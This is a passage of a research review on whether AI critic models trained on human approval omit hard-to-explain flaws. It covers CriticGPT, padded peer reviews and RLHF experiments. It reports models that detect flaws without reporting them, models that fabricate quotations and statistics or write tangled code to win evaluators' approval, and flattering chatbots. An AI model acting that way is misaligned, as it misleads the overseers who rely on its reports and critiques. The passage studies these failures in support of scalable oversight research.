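3. The critic writes one critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the summary with the less severe flaw is chosen.
4. Labellers compare the summaries that each method chose with the baseline. Even a perfect method can win only 75% of the time, because half the time it chooses the same summary as the random method, which counts as a draw.

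For summaries, choosing with the discriminator worked better than choosing with the critiques, so the model can apparently detect some flaws that it does not explain to people's satisfaction. The gap stayed about the same across five model sizes, so larger models got better at both tasks without explaining a greater share of the flaws they could detect.

The researchers repeated the comparison on artificial tasks where a program could check every critique. The gap was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but it was negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions, meaning that critiques did better than the discriminator on both. This may be partly because the procedure favours the critic. The critic can guess at a flaw, and the person or program checking the critique will discard a wrong guess. The discriminator gets no such help, so the real gap may be larger than the measured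 one.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, called the gap "surprisingly small" in the December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike reported that the team had since struggled to find a clean example of the gap in toy tasks or in code, but was still worried that it did not shrink as models grew.

The helpfulness score cannot have caused the gap, although the gap looks like evidence of legibility bias, because in the main comparison the critic wrote only one critique of each summary and there was no selection by score. When the researchers chose the best of eight critiques by helpfulness score, the critiques became a better guide to which summary was worse. Selecting by score therefore recovered some of what the critic had failed to convey. Showing a person all eight critiques and using the most severe valid one worked better still. This could mean that selecting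 by score discarded some severe critiques, but a person who sees eight critiques also has more chances to find a good one. A comparison with a single critique chosen for its predicted severity would have been more informative, but the researchers had not trained a model to predict severity.

One result in the paper hints that choosing from too many summaries can backfire. The researchers had the model write several summaries and chose the one whose critique people found least damaging. Choosing from four summaries gave consistently better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than from four. A larger set is more likely to include a summary whose flaws the critic fails to explain, and this method will tend to pick it. The result is noisy and concerns over-selection of summaries rather than critiques, but it suggests how a critic's omissions could do damage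 if developers used its critiques to train other models.

### Flaws that nobody can put into words

OpenAI summarised the gap by saying that the models know about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate". Legibility bias can explain only the cases where a model could articulate a problem but doesn't. Saunders and colleagues list the cases where it can't among the limits of their approach, which assumes that a model can put its reasons into words.

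Sometimes there may be no reason worth reporting. For instance, the discriminator might detect the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have flaws, and so correctly predict that a summary is flawed without identifying anything wrong with it. A critique that gave this reason would not help a reader.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, give a more recent example of how weakly a model's internal signals and its words can be connected. They inserted errors into chains of arithmetic and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect them. In small models with three to eight billion parameters, the probes told corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly. But when asked how confident they were, the models mostly gave one of two values, and they were wrong about equally often with either. The probes were also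 close to useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. A model therefore can't necessarily use a signal that a classifier can extract from it, let alone explain it. The study measured stated confidence, not critiques, so it doesn't show how often a critic could have explained such an error if asked.

Critics trained without human ratings can also be vague. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critics of mathematics solutions that learnt by imitating selected critiques from another model. They became much better at judging whether a solution was right, but often gave vague suggestions or just restated the problem. *RealCritic* (2025) makes a related criticism of a benchmark that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is correct, even if the critique is poor. Later projects such as *Critique-RL* (2025) use separate stages to train critics to detect errors and to suggest useful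 corrections.

The comparison between discriminator and critic can also miss any kind of flaw that labellers consistently overlook. The discriminator was trained on labels that counted a summary as flawed only if a labeller had found something wrong with it, so it learns to overlook the same flaws, and the gap can be zero even though neither method catches them. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan worried that developers might train critics to write "pseudo-critiques that sound good to us", and then train discriminators to spot whatever merely seems like a problem. Leike agreed that the concern was important and proposed to measure it, for example by training a deliberately deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight method catches it.

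Helpfulness labels have one advantage over asking people directly whether work is flawed. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Labellers who look for flaws unaided will pass code that contains it, so a discriminator trained on their verdicts will learn to pass it too. A critic might describe the vulnerability, and a helpfulness model might correctly predict that people would recognise it after reading the description.

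That depends on readers knowing enough to follow the description. Leike said in the interview that the team had run a preliminary experiment in which people who could not program used AI assistance to look for problems in code, but they did not know what questions to ask.

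## Critics of code: what ratings rewarded in CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described in June 2024, is the closest published case of a critic shaped by approval ratings. Unlike the summary critics of 2022, it was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the raters' preferences directly influenced what it wrote. It is an old model, of the GPT-4 generation, and Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, write that it was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. But McAleese and colleagues recorded in unusual detail what they asked of the raters and which tendencies the critic developed.

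### Planting the bugs

CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, mostly in Python, and attached each comment to a passage quoted from the answer. The answers were short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens (words or word fragments).

For most of the training data, a contractor inserted subtle bugs into the answer, then described each one as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

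That rule was loose, even when contractors followed it. If a critic's attempts are independent, a bug it catches half the time has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of being missed at least once in three attempts, which meets the rule. A bug it catches nine times in ten still has about a 27% chance of meeting it. Even so, the procedure made the bugs noticeably harder for critics and the research team to find.

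The three attempts favour bugs that are hard to find, which aren't necessarily hard to explain. But the contractor also had to think of each bug and describe it, which probably excluded those that were hardest to conceive or explain. A contractor could hardly plant the ticket website's double sale in a single short block of code, because that fault depends on the order in which code in three files runs.

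### What the raters judged

After planting the bugs, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor answered every question about each critique on a seven-point scale.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
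| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem (a false flaw)? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | Worst | Best |

McAleese and colleagues use an example to explain why they asked contractors separate questions. One critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. Another makes two quibbles, both true. The first has lower precision but is arguably more useful, and a single rating would not show why a contractor preferred one or the other.

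The reward model nevertheless learnt to predict only the overall rankings. The researchers told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor had to decide how to weigh finding a serious bug against making a false claim. Finding the planted bug therefore increased the critic's reward only to the extent that it improved the critique's ranking.

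The second question covers only problems that are both clear and severe, so a critique could leave out a severe but unclear problem and still get full marks. "Clear" may have meant only that the problem was beyond doubt, but a contractor who could not follow the explanation of the double sale could hardly have called it beyond doubt.

### Why the planted bugs mattered

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs so that raters would have a known problem to look for. They also did it because style affects which critique people prefer, and because many ordinary answers contain no severe problem, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little.

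The agreement rates support this approach. Contractors agreed most about whether a critique included the known bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when they had no known bug to refer to, but agreed considerably more when they had a planted bug and its description.

The contractors could have shared a weak bias towards legible flaws even though they often disagreed. Their disagreement is evidence against a strong bias, because contractors who always preferred the critique with the easiest flaw would have agreed with one another. But suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the critique with the more legible flaw. Two raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on enough such comparisons could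 still learn the preference.

The researchers also trained critics only on ratings of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of the human evaluators. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a poorer reward model.

Legibility bias could have contributed, since the raters of unaltered code had no description to help them recognise an obscure but serious bug. But random disagreement or a shortage of serious bugs to learn from would also weaken the critic. A breakdown of the missed bugs by severity and legibility would help to separate these explanations, but the published result is only an overall comparison.

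Planting bugs also helps contractors recognise only the bugs they planted. Suppose that ChatGPT's code for the ticket website already allows the double sale, and a contractor adds the crash caused by an empty basket. The contractor will immediately recognise a report of the crash, but the critic will still have to convince them that the double sale is a bug.

### Preferred critiques and bugs caught

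The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs kept out of its training and on natural bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. On the planted bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to those written by people more than 80% of the time. It also caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The gaps in knowledge are relevant to the ratings too, because the same pool of contractors rated the critiques. A contractor who does not know a library may miss a bug in how the code uses it, and may also struggle to judge a critic's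 claim about such a bug.

On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and to ChatGPT's equally often. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and false flaws. But these figures also measure contractors' approval. If the contractors tended to prefer easily understood flaws, a critic trained to satisfy that preference would also do well when contractors from the same pool compared it with others.

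The natural bugs were also a favourable sample, because the researchers took them from answers that an earlier rater had marked down while pointing out a clear issue. A person had therefore already found and described every one. They were easier to catch than the planted bugs and less severe on average. A critic could do very well on them and still fail to report every severe bug that people find hard to explain.

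The count of planted bugs caught is better evidence, because a rater who has the bug's description can judge fairly objectively whether the critic caught it. The count shows that approval training, with this help for the raters, did not reduce the critic to trivial remarks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) credits the CriticGPT work with testing natural bugs and showing that critics that report more also raise more false alarms. It adds that the reported quantity is "a preference or a per-critique comparison". Neither kind of figure gives the share of all severe flaws that the critic reported.

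Critiques written by teams of a contractor and CriticGPT give a small clue about what the overall ratings rewarded. The contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and false flaws. Raters preferred them to unassisted human critiques in 60.4% of cases, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. That difference is well within the margin of error, so raters may in fact have liked the teams' critiques slightly better. But removing false flaws brought no visible gain in approval, perhaps because raters had not noticed them or because contractors had also deleted some good comments.

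McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, mostly for tasks other than coding. When the critique identified a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

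The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it was, because the 24% is a share of the answers it objected to, not of all the answers it read. Some contractors may also have believed in flaws that didn't exist, a kind of mistake that OpenAI acknowledges. But a critic that found only trivial flaws would rarely have lowered a rating substantially. Answers whose critiques received high scores from the reward model were also more likely to have a real problem. These results make an extreme form of the bias unlikely, at least for flaws that people can recognise once a critic has described them.

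### Searching for longer critiques

With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's claims were more often right, but it caught fewer natural bugs than it might have and could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers added a search procedure to get longer critiques without too many spurious claims.

1. The procedure makes the critic begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and collects four possible continuations.
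2. It keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores.
3. It makes the critic quote another passage in each of these, and collects four continuations of each. It repeats the selection and extension until there have been four rounds.
4. It chooses one of the resulting 28 critiques, using the rule below.

The chosen critique is the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

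A larger length modifier gives a bigger bonus for each comment, which makes critiques longer. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques with averages of two to five quoted passages. They used the setting that averaged about four for most of their results. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and false flaws.

In the illustrative model, this bonus offsets the penalty for each comment, and any bonus above 0.1 makes the double sale worth including. The search can therefore recover a serious flaw that selecting by ordinary approval would omit.

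But the rule adds comments in order of expected approval, so the comments about the invented discount bug and the variable name come before the one about the double sale. So would another false claim that raters found slightly more convincing than the double sale. The length modifier changes how many comments the critic makes, but correcting a preference for flaws that are easy to understand would require changing their order.

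The caution is ambiguous evidence. Raters who distrust claims they cannot check would make a critic less willing to report obscure bugs, which would produce this lower recall. But a critic that had only learnt to avoid false alarms would also report less. McAleese and colleagues mention a third cause, that they trained CriticGPT with less computing power than ChatGPT.

They checked this by training a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computing power to CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than this version. Their way of collecting ratings was evidently better for training a critic than ChatGPT's usual data. But both models learnt from human ratings, so the comparison does not show how a critic trained without them would behave.

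The researchers also did not find out which critique length is best. The right balance depends on whether the critiques help people train better models, and they judged it too expensive to run a full training process for every setting. They warn that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the ratings people give with its help. For example, if it regularly omitted timing faults, contractors who relied on it might regularly rate code containing them highly.

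### The error types that disappeared

CriticGPT learnt to omit many types of error, which is the finding that sounds most like legibility bias. McAleese and colleagues noticed this when they compared its performance on planted and natural bugs. Before they added the search, its advantage over ChatGPT was greater on the planted bugs, and the types of error it omitted were rarer among the planted bugs than among the natural ones.

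The most likely explanation is that the training data didn't match real mistakes. A critic that is rarely rewarded for reporting a type of error will tend to stop reporting it, however easy the error is to explain. The omitted types may even have been easier than average to explain. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones, so the types that were common only among natural bugs could well include many obvious, minor errors, which legibility bias would lead a critic to report rather than omit.

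A similar mismatch arises in training without human ratings. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a single model alternated between planting bugs in working code and repairing them. Automatic tests checked whether each bug was real and whether each repair worked. The model got better at repairing bugs made by language models but worse at repairing those written by people, because the bugs it planted became less realistic. The reward did not depend on anyone understanding the bugs, so human raters' preference for easily understood flaws cannot have caused the decline.

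Choi and colleagues reduced the drift by mixing a small collection of realistic bugs into the repair training and giving the model an extra reward for planting bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. Although they trained models to repair code, not to criticise it, their work bears on McAleese and colleagues' suggestion that models should plant the bugs in future. A model may produce more bugs than contractors can, but those bugs will not necessarily resemble the mistakes a critic has to find.

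Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that planting errors was of limited use in mathematics as well. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, they had a model insert errors into correct solutions and then criticise them, an approach they took from CriticGPT. They switched to giving the model a correct solution to consult while it wrote critiques for its own training.

How easy a fault is to explain could still have indirectly affected what CriticGPT omitted. Contractors planted only bugs that they could invent and describe, so faults that are hard to put into words were probably rare in the training data. The critic might then have learnt to omit them even if every rater had judged every critique perfectly. Changing the rating form would not remove this bias, because it would come from the choice of examples. McAleese and colleagues do not list the types of fault CriticGPT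 omitted, so readers cannot tell whether they included ones that are hard to explain.

### A security hole and two lesser complaints

In one published sample, the critic reported a severe flaw and overstated lesser ones in the same critique. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file at a given location only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code converted the location to a full path and checked that it started with "/safedir".

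There are two ways round this check. The path "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir" but leads to a different directory. The safe directory might also contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. The link's path passes the check, but opening the link opens a file somewhere else.

CriticGPT pointed out both problems, and the flaw is serious. According to *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, a guideline from the open-source cloud computing project OpenStack, failing to check paths properly can let an attacker read or write any file that the program can. *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, from the documentation for the security scanning tool CodeQL, rates a Java version of the look-alike directory mistake 9.3 out of 10 for security severity.

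The flaw is also easy to miss. The task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which people attempted several programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Only 12% of those with the assistant and 29% of those without it wrote a secure solution to this task. The assistant often suggested checking the start of the path, as ChatGPT later did. So CriticGPT's approval training had not stopped it from reporting a severe flaw that many programmers overlook. Once described, though, the flaw is fairly easy to confirm with an example, so it is a less demanding test than the double sale.

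The suggested fix was less impressive. CriticGPT recommended Python's "commonpath" function or some more robust method. "commonpath" compares whole directory names, so it would reject "/safedir_private". But according to the documentation for Python's *os.path*, resolving symbolic links requires a different function, "realpath", which ChatGPT's code did not use. OpenStack recommends using the two together. A programmer who only put "commonpath" into the existing check would fix one of the two problems CriticGPT had named, and Perry and colleagues would still class the result as only partially secure. A rater who judged the comment by reading it could easily give it full credit.

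The critic's other two comments were about less important issues. One was that the code opened files only for reading, which might lead to "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the task had not asked for the ability to write. The other was that the error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of these issues. The critique ended with a statement that all the issues had to be addressed, as if they were equally urgent.

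Legibility bias does not explain this directly, because the critic did report the severe flaw. But ratings could encourage exaggeration. In the illustrative model, each extra point of perceived severity raises the expected reward by k, the chance that the rater finds the claim convincing. Exaggerating the variable-name problem therefore adds 0.95 per point, whereas exaggerating the double sale adds only 0.2. A critic that learnt to exaggerate where doing so increases the reward most would make easily understood flaws look more serious than they are, and narrow the apparent gap in severity between them and the worst flaws.

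The rating form may also have encouraged exaggeration. Contractors marked critiques down for nitpicks, but they may not have recognised a nitpick that sounded like a security risk. A handful of samples cannot show that training caused the exaggeration, though, since the model might have written in the same alarmed style before training.

A second sample shows how hard such claims can be to judge. The code encrypted a message but discarded the authentication tag, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. CriticGPT flagged this, and also flagged the import name of the encryption library as risky. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a false flaw. The missing tag is a real weakness by the standard of Perry and colleagues, so the comment about the name is presumably the false one. A rater without experience of encryption in Python would have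 had little reason to trust one comment more than the other.

### Scattered bugs and contest problems

McAleese and colleagues note that they did not investigate complex bugs in real programs, which can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain. The hypothesis depends most on this kind of flaw. The critic also could not read several files or look around a larger project.

The format of the critiques also makes some bugs harder to report, because each comment is attached to a quoted passage. A critic can easily quote a misleading variable name, but the double sale has no single faulty line, since the lines that check the seat, take the payment and mark the seat as sold may each look correct in isolation. The critic could quote one of them and describe the others, but its training data would have given it little practice at this. If such a critic missed scattered bugs,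 the cause might be the format or the training examples, even if raters were willing to reward a long explanation.

An experiment with programming-contest problems came closer to testing whether critiques help people reach correct verdicts. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt hard problems repeatedly until it had produced both a solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions, each with a critique, and had twenty minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

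McAleese and colleagues say this happened because the critics could not spot the bugs, not because they spotted them and left them out, though the result looks like what would happen if a critic pointed out superficial flaws and ignored the fatal one. They suspect the contest was uneven, since finding the solutions had taken a great many attempts, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, and a stronger one might have helped.

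McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code, hoping to learn which flaws the critic might detect but not report. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator missed so many bugs that critics could find that it was a poor guide to what the critic could detect. The researchers left the gap between detecting and explaining flaws to future work, including whether CriticGPT could still recognise the errors it had learnt to omit.

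## Experiments on people: approval without correctness or benefit

CriticGPT's raters compared critiques that differed in many ways at once, so their preferences give only hints about which differences influenced them. A controlled experiment can vary one feature of a text and measure how people's ratings change. Few such experiments use AI critiques, and most use scientific reviews, answers with supporting arguments, or feedback to learners.

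### Padded reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on ratings of critiques at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, they took ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the review's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then gave each of 458 experienced reviewers one of the papers with either the original review or the padded one, chosen at random, and asked them to rate the review out of 7.

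The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Evaluators also rated their agreement with four statements about the review on a five-point scale. Padding had the largest effect, 0.83 points, on the statement that the review covered all the required aspects. It had effects of between 0.25 and 0.37 points on the other three statements, which were about understanding, evidence and constructiveness.

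The coverage result is the most worrying for AI critics. A rater who judges coverage is estimating whether anything is missing, and the padding added nothing that was missing. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors a similar question about missed problems, but those contractors had planted a bug, so they knew at least one thing to look for.

Because Goldberg and colleagues kept the criticisms the same and assigned the versions at random, the padding almost certainly caused the difference. However, they used only ten reviews, and the evaluators were volunteers who knew that they were in an experiment and that their ratings had no consequences. (Earlier work that they cite found a similar preference for length in AI judges.)

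Length can still be a sign of quality in ordinary reviews. Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, matched 58,093 published papers with reports from Publons, a website where reviewers record their work. Among the roughly 37,000 reports of 200 to 3,000 words, papers with longer reports received more citations in eight of nine statistical models, after allowing for the journal's impact factor, the field, funding and other factors. Among reports shorter than 200 words, length made no difference to citations.

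Maddi and Miotti conclude that thorough reports improve papers, but their data can't establish this, because a paper that interests its reviewers may attract both long reports and many citations. They also warn that reviewers may upload only the reports they are proud of.

The two studies are compatible. Reviewers usually write more when they have more to say, so readers who take length as a sign of thoroughness will often be right. Goldberg and colleagues deliberately broke the link between length and thoroughness. Training a critic on ratings could have the same effect, since padding a critique is much easier than finding another flaw.

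A preference for length might work against legibility bias, since rewarding every extra comment also rewards mentioning the double sale. But a critic could also learn to satisfy that preference with padding, without mentioning the double sale.

Ratings also respond to substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers sent reviewers a made-up medical manuscript with known flaws, then asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer reported. This is evidence that approval depends on more than style, although counting flaws does not distinguish fatal ones from trivial ones.

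Goldberg and colleagues also found that critiques were no easier to judge than the work they criticised. When two evaluators rated the same two reviews and neither rated them equal, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. The figure for papers at an earlier NeurIPS was 25% to 30%. Saunders and colleagues had found the same with summaries.

### Ratings from the person being criticised

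When a critic learns from its users' reactions, those users often wrote the work it criticises, whereas the contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques were not defending their own work.

Authors are poor judges of reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally. On average, authors rated the unfavourable review 1.4 points lower, which is two and a half times the effect of padding.

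This makes it harder to interpret the largest survey of AI-written critiques, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues supplied one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers under full review at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. They asked authors and committee members to assess both the AI and the human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews were rated better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, they led by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and by 0.48 for thoroughness, but were 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance badly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the top five complaints.

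People can evidently notice that a critic nitpicks and still like its critiques. If developers trained a critic on such overall approval, it might keep nitpicking, because its other qualities would outweigh that flaw in the ratings. The survey doesn't show that approval caused the nitpicking, since Biswas and colleagues built their system by giving an existing model a series of instructions, without training it on ratings of its reviews.

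The comparison with human reviewers should also count for less in the AI's favour, because respondents knew which review was the AI's and chose whether to answer. The AI reviews made no recommendation to accept or reject, so authors had less reason to resent them. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

In a separate test of the same system, Biswas and colleagues planted flaws in published papers and checked each stage of the system's work. The stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted significance flaws, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some flaws it had found. Ratings can't be the direct cause here either. The system may have lost the flaws when it merged the findings of five stages into one review.

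Users may also dislike disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Another had no special instructions, and the other two were flattering to different degrees. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Yet people were least satisfied with the most accurate version, rating it 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and they found it the least respectful of the four.

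Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to a blunter tone. The policy questions had no right answers either, so nobody in the study was choosing falsehood over truth. Tone may matter to authors too: *Beyond Imitation*, a study of an AI paper reviewer, reports a weak tendency among its users to prefer criticism framed as a way to improve the paper. (*Beyond Imitation* (2026) asked researchers to judge reviews of manuscripts they had uploaded themselves.)

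A critic has to point out flaws, so training it on ratings from the people it criticises could push it towards mild criticism. This could look just like legibility bias. A programmer may prefer a remark about a variable name to a warning about the double sale because the remark is easier to understand or because it is less unpleasant to hear. Telling these explanations apart requires ratings from people with no stake in the work.

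### Answers trained to win approval

Those studies measured what people like but didn't train a model on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approximations of human approval, then tested real people on the models' outputs.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

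Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming they had too few ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on such tests, and this reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

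| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

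Evaluators' comments give some idea of what went wrong. In the reading task, the trained model made up quotations and statistics that people found authoritative, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, it wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

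Training for approval made these programs less legible, whereas the hypothesis about critics predicts that critics will favour what is legible. This is because a model that writes code benefits when the rater can't see its flaws, while a critic gets credit only for flaws the rater can see. The two tendencies could combine badly, because the flaws left in code written to win approval would be the obscure ones, which a critic trained on approval would be inclined to leave out.

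As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models were right more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. In reading, though, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure". A critic rewarded only for being right might similarly report the double sale without persuading people.

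### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the training program had cut each passage to a few hundred words, which they estimated left too little information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have identified correct answers. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

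Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

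They did not repeat the tests on people or the other reading experiment. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In their post on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the post, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

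The critique badly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. It does not affect the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the passages. That finding shows how easily a model that has learnt to sound right can mislead people.

The flawed set-up also resembles the situation that the hypothesis describes. A reward model that is given an argument but not the passage is like a rater who reads a warning about the double sale but can't follow the three files. It can reward only what sounds plausible. Once the full text was available, being right was rewarded. But Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both models at once, so we can't tell from their result how much of the improvement came from giving it to the reward model.

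### Explanations that convince whether or not they are right

A critique is a verdict with an explanation. If explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, people's approval would be a fairly good guide to a critic's quality. Several experiments have given people the same kind of AI advice with and without an explanation, and the explanations mostly did not help them tell good advice from bad.

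In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people agree more with an AI's answers to factual questions, whether or not the answers were correct. When the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, 17.2% of people's own answers were right, a smaller share than when it gave no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

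The improvement for correct advice means that people reject some true claims because the explanation is poor. Raters would do the same if a critic explained the double sale badly. In the illustrative model, persuasive writing helps the report of the double sale most, but it also helps the report of the invented discount bug more than it helps the true remark about the variable name.

Confidence is an equally poor guide to accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict an AI model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

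Longer explanations have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were more confident in an AI's answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling which answers were likely to be correct. This fits the finding on padded reviews, although these participants judged whether an answer was true, while Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators rated the quality of reviews.

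Making explanations more persuasive doesn't help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction had some ability to judge it, since they relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people beat the AI's own accuracy with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none.

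In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), however, people who checked claims using retrieved passages were more confident than those who had only an AI's explanation, and they were too confident when they were wrong. People may similarly trust critics that quote the work they criticise, as CriticGPT did.

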